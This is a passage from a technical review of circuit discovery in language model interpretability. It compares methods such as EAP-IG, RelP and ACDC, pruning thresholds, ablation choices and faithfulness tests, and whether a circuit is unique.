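The experiments so far mostly compared runs of one method, but the choice of method can change a circuit more than a change of task does. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same prompts, for five models and six tasks. The Spearman correlation between the two methods' component scores for the same prompt (1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated) averaged 0.36. Each task circuit contains the nodes that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for whole components and 0.16 for neurons. By comparison, EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

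Switching from EAP-IG to RelP on the same task changes the circuit more than keeping EAP-IG and switching tasks, for example from addition to science questions. This is partly because EAP-IG returns much the same components for every task. RelP's circuits for different tasks shared only 11% to 31% of their combined components, depending on the model and the circuit size. The 23% overlap between the two methods is therefore low compared with EAP-IG's overlap across tasks, but typical of RelP's.

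The rankings agreed most in the two Llama 3.2 models (correlations of 0.39 to 0.61, depending on the task) and least in the two Gemma 2 models (0.13 to 0.42). Even in the Llama models, the task circuits overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. The correlation covers all 700 components of such a model, including hundreds that rank low under both methods, while a circuit includes only the top-ranked components.

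### What the two methods measure

Both methods multiply the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to that component. EAP-IG gets this estimate by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. RelP gets it from a single backward pass:

S(c) ≈ (a − a′) · r(x′)

Here *r(x′)* is the relevance signal that reaches component *c* on the corrupted prompt. RelP runs the model forward in the normal way and changes only the rules for sending the signal back:

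- Activation functions pass back the ratio of their output to their input, where an ordinary gradient would pass back the slope. The SiLU function, which is common in current language models, is flat at an input of about −1.28, so its gradient there is zero. Its output at that point is −0.28, and RelP passes back −0.28 / −1.28, or 0.22.
- Attention patterns count as constants, and so do the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size. The signal goes back through the information that a head copies, but not through the choice of where the head attends.
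- In a gated MLP block, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input, RelP halves the signal. Otherwise each copy would get full credit for the product.

The ratio rule addresses the flat-slope problem that led to EAP-IG, and it needs one backward pass instead of five. But the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, and RelP would not count that effect because it treats attention as constant. It should therefore favour heads that write the answer directly.

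The two methods also differed in the direction of the test. Because Li and Subramani took RelP's signal on the corrupted prompt, it estimates the effect of putting a clean activation into a corrupted run. EAP-IG's estimate mixes gradients from the corrupted prompt with gradients from most of the way towards the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains why direction matters. If either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting one in a clean run changes little, so that test finds neither. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so that test finds both. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys it, while restoring just one does nothing. Some of the difference between the circuits may therefore come from the direction of the test rather than from RelP's rules.

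### Why EAP-IG's circuits contain so many MLP blocks

The contrast is clearest for IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where MLP blocks made up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit and 19% of the RelP circuit. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components for each prompt, which left three components, the EAP-IG circuit consisted entirely of MLP blocks and the RelP circuit entirely of attention heads, so the two circuits shared no components.

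Averaged over the six tasks, MLP blocks made up about 42% of RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models and more than 93% of EAP-IG's. In the Llama and Qwen models, both methods gave shares between 30% and 41%. EAP-IG's lower share there doesn't mean it treats MLP blocks differently, because the share also depends on how many MLP blocks the model has relative to the size of the circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components is small enough for MLP blocks to fill almost all of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% is 70 components, but the model has only 28 MLP blocks. EAP-IG typically picked 17 to 28 of them, depending on the task, and heads filled the remaining places.

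RelP may rank these blocks lower because its rules discount indirect effects. Many MLP blocks affect the answer indirectly, by supplying information that influences where later heads attend or that later MLP blocks process further. RelP ignores effects on attention and halves the signal at every gated MLP block it passes through, whereas EAP-IG counts these routes in full. This would also explain why EAP-IG's circuits include more components from early layers, which are furthest from the output.

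It is hard to tell which method is more accurate. Li and Subramani zeroed each circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random control set. The difference averaged 56% of normal accuracy for EAP-IG's circuits and 11% for RelP's, which suggests that EAP-IG found the parts that matter. But the control should contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, and EAP-IG's circuits contain more than half of each model's MLP blocks. No control from outside the circuit can match that, so part of the gap may only reflect the damage from removing MLP blocks.

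For neurons, the two methods performed almost equally well (0.49 for EAP-IG and 0.50 for RelP), although their circuits shared few neurons. Either those few shared neurons account for most of the circuits' performance, or the model needs many more neurons than either method returns. Zeroing the shared and unshared neurons separately would help show which is true.

### Seven settings of the same method

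EAP-IG and RelP are separate methods, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Méloux and colleagues varied the settings within the EAP family while keeping the model, task and prompts fixed. They used plain EAP, standard EAP-IG and two variants. One blends the internal activations of the clean and corrupted prompts instead of their token vectors, and the other averages the gradients at those two prompts without blending them. They also tried taking the median of edge scores over prompts instead of the sum, and replacing activations with average ones instead of corrupted ones.

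The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Error is the circuit error from the bootstrap experiment (lower is better). Overlap is the Jaccard index with the median circuit, a central example of the seven. On each task, the median circuit is identical to at least one of the seven.

| Setting | Greater-Than: edges | Error | Overlap | IOI: edges | Error | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
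| EAP | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG (standard) | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, median over prompts | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 6 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, average activations | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averages for each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Gradient at the two ends only | 16 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

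The circuits are so small that the lowest overlaps depend on only a few edges. The overlap of 0.07 on IOI means a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit share one edge, and the overlap of 0.09 on Greater-Than means a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit share three. The index overstates the difference between standard EAP-IG and the median circuit on Greater-Than. Their overlap is 0.57, which for these sizes is only possible if all 16 of the EAP-IG circuit's edges are among the median circuit's 28.

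The caveat from the bootstrap experiment applies here too, because the IOI circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Different settings can also produce similar circuits that fail to match the model. The circuits for subject–verb agreement were the most alike (overlaps of 0.53 to 1.00), but they gave a different answer from the model on about three quarters of the prompts.

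The errors also depend very little on which edges the circuit contains. On IOI, all five settings that use corrupted activations have an error of 0.69, whether the circuit has three edges or 12, and their KL divergences from the full model are the same to two digits. On Greater-Than, the same five settings all have an error of 0.20, and their KL divergences again match. Most likely, circuits this small barely move the output away from the corrupted run, so the error mainly measures how often the corrupted run happens to give the model's usual answer. If so, an error of 0.20 doesn't show that a Greater-Than circuit works, and the Greater-Than circuits from the bootstrap experiment, whose error was 0.21, are weaker evidence about working circuits than they first appear.

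GPT-2 small has the same problem on IOI. The circuits from different settings had errors of only 0.10 to 0.14, but their overlaps with the median circuit ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. The lowest overlap was for a five-edge circuit that shares one edge with the 20-edge median circuit and has practically the same error. Hanna and colleagues needed far larger circuits to reproduce this behaviour, so it isn't plausible that five edges do so on 90% of prompts. The test is probably too lenient to tell the circuits apart.

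The number of edges varied greatly too. In the original Llama-3.2-1B, the seven settings returned between 5 and 448 edges for IOI.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several choices at once on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, including how they resampled the prompts, and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The circuits therefore all left out the same 98.6% or so of the graph, but they overlapped much less in the edges they included. Only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and a handful in more than 80%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

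### ACDC against EAP-IG

ACDC runs each patch instead of estimating its effect, so one might expect it to do better than EAP-IG where the estimates are poor. Bayat Makou and colleagues report the most lopsided comparison, on a copying task in Pythia models. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones.

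Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges. In the three largest models (410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters), ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2% to 15%. They argue that this is because EAP-IG scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which may not form a path from the prompt to the output. ACDC tests each removal on the edges that remain, and it keeps an edge if cutting it would break the only remaining path.

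This explanation is reasonable, since Hanna and colleagues found that small EAP circuits can consist of unconnected pieces. But in GPT-2 small the rule for selecting edges seems to matter little. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares greedy selection with a rule modelled on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which builds the circuit step by step and should keep it connected. The two rules performed similarly on IOI, Greater-Than and a gender-bias task. Running the same comparison on the larger Pythia models would test whether disconnected edges cause EAP-IG's failure there.

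Other comparisons favour EAP-IG or find little difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues themselves note that EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a public benchmark for circuit discovery. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tests methods against circuits known in advance, and finds that ACDC and EAP-IG have almost the same edge AUROC (0.956 and 0.949). Edge AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

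A method can have a high AUROC and still return a useless circuit. Suppose a behaviour depends on a chain of four edges in a graph of 10,000, and a method ranks three of them at the top and the last one 500th. Its AUROC is 0.99, because the last edge still ranks above 95% of the edges outside the chain. But a 100-edge circuit built from this ranking leaves out that edge, so it can't reproduce the behaviour. Two methods with almost the same AUROC can therefore return circuits that perform very differently.

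ACDC's thresholds determined how many edges each method could keep, roughly 900 to 3,500 in the three larger models, so the result shows that EAP-IG needs more edges than ACDC on this task, but not how many more. The result also comes from a single artificial task, and a purely copying behaviour may depend on a few long chains more than other behaviours do.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. A slightly better faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that one method finds better circuits than another.

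ACDC also has practical drawbacks. Its original code failed on the Pythia models in preliminary tests, so Bayat Makou and colleagues switched to another implementation. Their whole extraction pipeline took about 736 hours of GPU time. This compute requirement matters most to anyone repeating the search many times to check that the circuit is stable.

### The threshold

Even with a fixed method and fixed scores, the user has to decide how many edges to keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 ACDC thresholds on each Pythia model, from 0.01 down to 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. For each model, they picked a threshold that no other threshold beat on both circuit size and closeness to the full model. The resulting circuits contained between 2.6% of the edges in the largest model and 32.9% in the smallest.

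Moving one step up or down from the chosen threshold changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. This limits the Jaccard index between circuits found at neighbouring thresholds. If one circuit is half the size of another, their index can't exceed 0.5 even when the larger one contains all of the smaller one, and at a third of the size it can't exceed 0.33. Two researchers who use the same prompts could thus report an index that looks like serious disagreement when they differ only in using neighbouring thresholds.

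Changing the threshold had much less effect on how well the circuits worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested circuits found on words of one frequency on words of another, and moving to a neighbouring threshold changed performance by at most 5.5 percentage points. Most of the edges that were added or removed when the threshold changed contributed little to the behaviour.

Thresholds also matter in newer methods that work with features instead of components. An attribution graph shows how learned features directly affect each other on a single prompt. Researchers compute it on a more interpretable stand-in for the model. The full graphs are far too large to read, so users prune them with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Each threshold sets the share of total influence that the remaining nodes or edges must account for.

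*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned the same graphs with different thresholds, so differences between the circuits could not come from the prompts or the scores. Across three settings, from strict to loose, only 2.5% of the edges found in any circuit appeared in all three, and 73% appeared only under the loosest. Each looser circuit contained the stricter ones, so the low overlap came entirely from their difference in size. The strictest had 625 edges and the loosest about 25,000, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.025.

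Parekh then used nine settings that were not nested. Some kept few nodes but many edges, and others did the opposite. The average index between pairs of circuits was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are low partly because Parekh deliberately chose contrasting settings. Still, they show that an analyst can get quite different circuits from one graph without choosing an obviously unreasonable threshold, at least on the short factual prompts tested.

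### The corrupted input

EAP, EAP-IG and RelP all score a component using the difference between its activations on the original and corrupted inputs. If its activation is the same on both, its score is zero, however much the model relies on it. The choice of corrupted input therefore determines which parts of the computation these methods can find.

In the IOI example, Hanna and colleagues corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Sally", so that no name repeats. Li and Subramani swapped the roles of the two names, so that "Mary" repeats and the right answer becomes "John". A head that only signals that some name has repeated scores high with the "Sally" prompt, because it is active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. It scores zero with the swapped prompt, because it gives the same signal on both. Heads that carry information about which name has repeated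 can score high with either corruption. Both of the resulting circuits can be correct, because the first includes the detection of the repetition and the second mostly the identity of the name.

Using average activations can also change the circuit. In the Greater-Than experiment by Méloux and colleagues, switching from corrupted to average activations kept all 16 edges of the standard EAP-IG circuit and added 12 more. Averaging separately at each token position gave 33 edges, only 14 of them in the 28-edge circuit, and doubled the error to 0.41. But the replacement values don't always matter. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found the same 20 edges for IOI with corrupted and average activations.

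Some researchers add random noise to the token vectors instead of writing a corrupted prompt. Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small, and the circuits changed with the amplitude. The overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, had its highest coefficient of variation at an amplitude of about 0.2. Perhaps weak noise leaves the prompt's information intact and strong noise always destroys it, while the effect of intermediate noise depends on the random draw. The value 0.2 probably doesn't carry over to other models, whose token vectors have a different scale. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search over a range of amplitudes, since a circuit that appears only within a narrow range may be an artefact of the test.

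## How is a circuit tested, and can the test be trusted?

When different methods or settings return different circuits for the same task, researchers need a way to tell which circuits are right. Because nobody knows the true circuit of a trained model such as GPT-2 small, they test circuits by switching off parts of the model and seeing what happens to its behaviour.

### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

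A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the model is switched off. Faithfulness measures this. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is switched off. It is minimal if every edge in it matters.

A circuit can be sufficient, necessary or minimal without being all three. The whole model is sufficient and necessary for everything it does, but far from minimal. A circuit can be sufficient but not necessary if other parts of the model take over when an experimenter removes it, as the backup name movers do on the IOI task. A circuit can therefore fail a test of necessity even when it correctly describes what the intact model does.

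Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four versions of the test:

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore clean activations inside the circuit | The behaviour returns |
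| Corrupted | Restore clean activations outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

Corrupting everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. A head's restored clean output can also reach later components through edges outside the circuit, so an incomplete circuit may still bring the behaviour back.

### The score depends on the ablation

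The result of a test depends heavily on how the experimenter switches parts off (the ablation). Zhang and Nanda tested several ways of replacing activations and measuring the effect, and Miller and colleagues later examined a larger set of choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in, among other things, whether they ablated whole components or single edges, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated token positions separately.

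Miller and colleagues then retested the hand-drawn IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts, and kept circuit heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, the median recovery rose to well over 100%. Replacing averages with activations from corrupted prompts lowered the scores, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Miller and colleagues argue that with a different test, Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit much less and might have included different edges.

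Even the order of averaging affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One can instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The first method gives 4 / 4.5, or 89%. The second averages 75% and 200% to get 138%. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real IOI prompts.

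One reason for this sensitivity is that the ablation partly defines the task. The correct answer to every IOI prompt is a name, so averaging activations over many prompts keeps the information that a name comes next and removes only which name it is. Setting activations to zero removes both. Either test is valid, but only a circuit tested with zeros has to include the parts that make the model output a name.

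The replacement values also set the score that a useless circuit would get. In a task where Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, replacing all activations with averages gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because those activations lead the model to a wrong answer.

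Later work on automatically discovered circuits confirms the problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on the copying task separately for common and rare words. They took the edges that all the circuits shared, added the edges found for only one class of words, and measured how much accuracy rose. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose by 0.76 when the rest of the model had corrupted activations, by 0.14 with average activations and by less than 0.01 with zeros. A test that used only zeros would suggest that these edges do nothing, because zeros damage the larger models so badly that their accuracy is near chance whatever the circuit contains.

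Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form its discoverers describe. If the description lists edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, the test should respect those. Miller and colleagues see no single correct option for the remaining choices, so they ask researchers to state the procedure and the task they expect the circuit to perform.

### Testing edges or testing components

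Many studies list a circuit's edges but test only its components, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. If any of a component's outgoing edges is in the circuit, all of them keep their clean activations. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit keep their clean activations.

A source-level test can leave many more edges switched on than the circuit contains. An attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only one of them, the test also leaves the other 408 switched on.

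Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on the core of edges that ACDC had found for every class of words. The core's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level in the smallest Pythia model. In the largest, it rose by 85 points, from about 12% of prompts answered correctly at edge level to about 97% at source level.

That 85-point gap is for an incomplete circuit. The complete ACDC circuits in the same model already had an edge-level accuracy of about 88%, so the looser test could add at most 12 points. Source-level evaluation is most harmful when important edges are missing, because it hides their absence. It can still show that a circuit contains the right components, which may be enough for choosing which heads to study, but it can't show how those heads are connected.

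A looser test doesn't always give a higher score. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores from ablating edges than from ablating whole heads. This may be because the extra edges that a component-level test leaves active include some that work against the right answer. Unlike accuracy, the share of the logit difference recovered can exceed 100%, so a higher score on that measure isn't necessarily better.

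Token positions raise a similar issue because most automatic methods include an edge at every position in the prompt or at none, even though it may matter at only one. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) scored edges separately for each position. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, their circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. A circuit that looks minimal when positions are ignored can therefore still contain a lot of unnecessary computation.

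### Why the score for a single prompt can explode

Faithfulness divides the circuit's shift in output, from the corrupted to the clean prompt, by the full model's shift. If the model's shift is close to zero, a small miss becomes an enormous error. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)| = |Q(model) − Q(circuit)| / |Q(model)|

where *Q* is the shift. Suppose that a circuit misses the model's shift by 0.20. If the model's shift is 0.8, the error is 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25, which most researchers would accept. If the model's shift is 0.01, the error is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. The circuit is equally far from the model in both cases.

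Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. For one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had an error of 0.267, while larger circuits had errors as high as about 80. They searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, so the large errors didn't come from using an average circuit that suited some prompts badly. Prompts with a small model shift tended to have the largest errors. When they measured the size of the miss without the division, it was larger on prompts with a large shift.

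Circuits of a fixed size also capture a smaller share of the model's shift when that shift is small, so division isn't the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. The most important edges change a lot between a prompt with a weak effect and one with a strong effect, while the many minor edges change little.

As a simplified example, suppose that two main edges contribute 0.30 each on a strong prompt and 20 minor edges contribute 0.01 each. The total shift is 0.80. A circuit of the two main edges captures 0.60 of it and misses 0.20, a relative error of 0.25. On a weak prompt, the main edges contribute only 0.03 each and the minor edges still contribute 0.01 each, so the total shift is 0.26. The same circuit captures 0.06 of it and again misses 0.20, but the relative error is now 0.77.

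Wu and colleagues therefore regard extreme scores on single prompts as mostly harmless. Miller and colleagues had been more worried. On IOI, they found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Division by a number near zero can explain the outliers but probably not the spread in the middle half, because GPT-2 small clearly prefers the right name on almost all IOI prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on certain kinds of harmless input. So some of the variation between prompts is a real weakness of the circuit.

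Averaging before dividing prevents the explosion, but it also lets overshoots on some prompts cancel undershoots on others. Haklay and colleagues also use a measure that needs no division, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model predict the same next token. This measure is probably too lenient, as is the circuit error that Méloux and colleagues use, which is also based on matching answers. The most informative report would probably give the average, the miss before division and the results on the worst prompts.

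### Which published circuits pass strict tests?

A faithfulness score of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this with statistical tests. They applied them to four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained models and to two built into artificial ones. Three of the tests are strict:

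- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. Shi and colleagues reject a circuit if the data show that its chance of outperforming the model is outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model should know nothing about the task. Its score should then be statistically independent of the full model's score across prompts.
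- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should do more damage than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the damage from irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges at a time. An edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that removing it does more damage than removing an added edge less than 90% of the time.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
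| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two built-in circuits | Artificial transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Two layers, attention only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Four layers, attention only | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues give conflicting results on whether the Docstring circuit is minimal. They count it as minimal in their main results, but report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

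The two circuits in GPT-2 small, the largest model tested, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

A good circuit can fail the strict tests, so failing them does not show that these circuits are worthless. The equivalence test measures only how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. The IOI circuit did better than the model on 24% of prompts and the Greater-Than circuit on 7%. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above and far below it equally often would pass.

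Passing can also be misleading. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure. The induction circuit, the only one from a trained model to pass the independence test, had a dataset of just 40 text sequences.

Shi and colleagues also ran two less strict tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Those random circuits probably lack something important, since each leaves out 10% of the edges. This is good evidence that the published circuits contain edges that matter, even though they leave out other edges that matter and include some unnecessary ones.

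Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing an equal number of random edges from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit moved the output further from normal than corrupting the whole model did. That can happen because a model with only its circuit corrupted mixes signals from two prompts, and the mixture may push the output beyond the corrupted answer. The effect vanished when Shi and colleagues used zeros as the replacement activations. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, especially when the replacement activations come from corrupted prompts.

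### Models with a known circuit

The built-in circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Researchers know the circuit because they know the program, so they can check directly whether a discovery method finds it.

Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. One Tracr model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads reads only the token positions from the input. These are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing the clean values with the corrupted ones changes nothing, and the edge that carries them seems irrelevant. Setting that edge to zero removes the positions and breaks the model.

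Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit but used corrupted prompts to search for the circuit. As a result, ACDC seemed to do poorly on these models with corrupted prompts and perfectly with zeros. When Miller and colleagues also used corrupted prompts to define the true circuit, ACDC and two other methods they had adapted to score edges recovered it perfectly.

Tracr models can therefore expose a method that fails in easy conditions, but success on them is little evidence that a method will work on ordinary language models. A compiled model contains little besides one program, with no backup heads, no other tasks that use the same components and few minor edges. InterpBench is somewhat more realistic because its small transformers are trained rather than compiled to carry out known algorithms in chosen components. But people still designed the circuits, and a model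 that learns a task freely may spread it over many more parts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a different kind of known-answer test. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of the models, direct ablation showed that the two behaviours used different groups of components. Circuit discovery then correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This shows that the method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but not that it would detect a subtle difference in a larger model.

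### The MIB benchmark

Comparisons between methods are hard to trust if each study uses its own ablation, tasks and circuit sizes. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardizes all three. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents particular variables. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

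In the circuit track, entrants submit either several circuits of different sizes or a score for every component, from which the benchmark can build the circuits. The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and uses the area under the curve, so entrants can't gain an advantage by choosing a convenient size. The standard version of EAP-IG, which blends token vectors, leads on average, but Bayat Makou and colleagues describe other gradient-based methods as still competitive. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable.

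MIB ranks methods by how faithful their circuits are on average over tasks, models and sizes, so the winner may not be the best method for a particular job. For example, a method that reaches a faithfulness of 0.2 with 1% of the edges and 1.0 with 10% has the same average as one that reaches 0.6 with both, but the second is better for someone who needs a small circuit. Averages can also hide failures on particular tasks, such as EAP-IG's low accuracy on the copying task in the larger Pythia models. Because the ranking is based on faithfulness, it also depends on the ablation used and doesn't show whether a method would find the same edges again.

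### Random circuits and random networks

How hard it is for a circuit to beat random circuits depends on how the random ones are built. Each of the 75 Pythia circuits from Bayat Makou and colleagues beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. But those sets didn't have to be connected, so many of them may have had no complete path from the prompt to the output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths, which makes them harder to beat.

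Both comparisons use random edges in a trained model. Another control is to run the whole discovery procedure on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers call positive results from such a network "dead salmon" findings, after a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found activity in a dead salmon while the experimenters showed it photographs of people. The analysis tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Circuit discovery also involves many comparisons. If a researcher tested each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at the 5% significance level, about 1,600 would pass even if none had any effect.

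If a method finds a neat and faithful circuit in a random network, then finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the model has learned a mechanism. The circuit in the random network may still be correct, because the network's outputs shift a little between clean and corrupted prompts and some of its edges cause that shift. Testing a method on random networks is therefore mainly a check on how people interpret circuits, for example when they describe a head as detecting repeated names. A method that finds nothing in a random network could still pick the wrong edges in a trained one.

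## Can several different circuits be equally correct?

If two runs return different circuits for the same task, the cause may be noise in the edge scores, which more prompts reduce. But the model may also contain several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. More prompts don't help then, because all of these circuits would still pass the test.

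Suppose someone wants to know the weights of two objects but can only weigh them together. Repeated weighings give a more precise total, but if the total is 5 kg, then 2 kg and 3 kg will always fit as well as 1 kg and 4 kg.

A stable circuit isn't necessarily the only correct one. With enough prompts, an algorithm with fixed settings will return practically the same circuit every time, but possibly only because it always breaks ties between equally good circuits in the same way. Bootstrap tests can therefore detect noise, but they can't prove that a circuit is unique.

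### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. There are only four possible inputs, so sampling noise is not a concern.

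They looked for explanations in two ways. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They enumerated the network's subgraphs, kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for ways to read the neurons in each one as logic gates such as AND and OR. An interpretation sets which activations of a neuron count as 0 and which as 1. It is valid if each neuron's value always matches what its gate would output given the values before it.

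This search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. These explanations can involve quite different steps. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, using interchange interventions. For example, one algorithm computes P = (A or B) and Q = (A and B), and outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. On the input (0, 0), P is 0 and the output is 0. If an experimenter changes P to 1, its value on the input (1, 0), the algorithm's output becomes 1. To make the same swap in the network, the experimenter runs it on (0, 0) with the neurons that supposedly represent P set to their activations from (1, 0). If those neurons represent P, the network should also output 1. The interchange intervention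 accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and both reached a perfect IIA of 1 in the same network. Each algorithm also fitted several different groups of neurons. So even a test that intervenes on the network's internals did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

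The figure of 45,500 probably overstates the number of distinct explanations. The definition of an interpretation doesn't fix which activation level counts as 1, so some explanations may differ only in how they label the levels. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with a few extra edges, and a rule that prefers the smallest circuit would eliminate those. The result that one algorithm fits several groups of neurons is harder to dismiss, because those explanations place the computation in different neurons.

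A six-neuron network is also much smaller than a language model. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size, so larger networks may well have more rival explanations.

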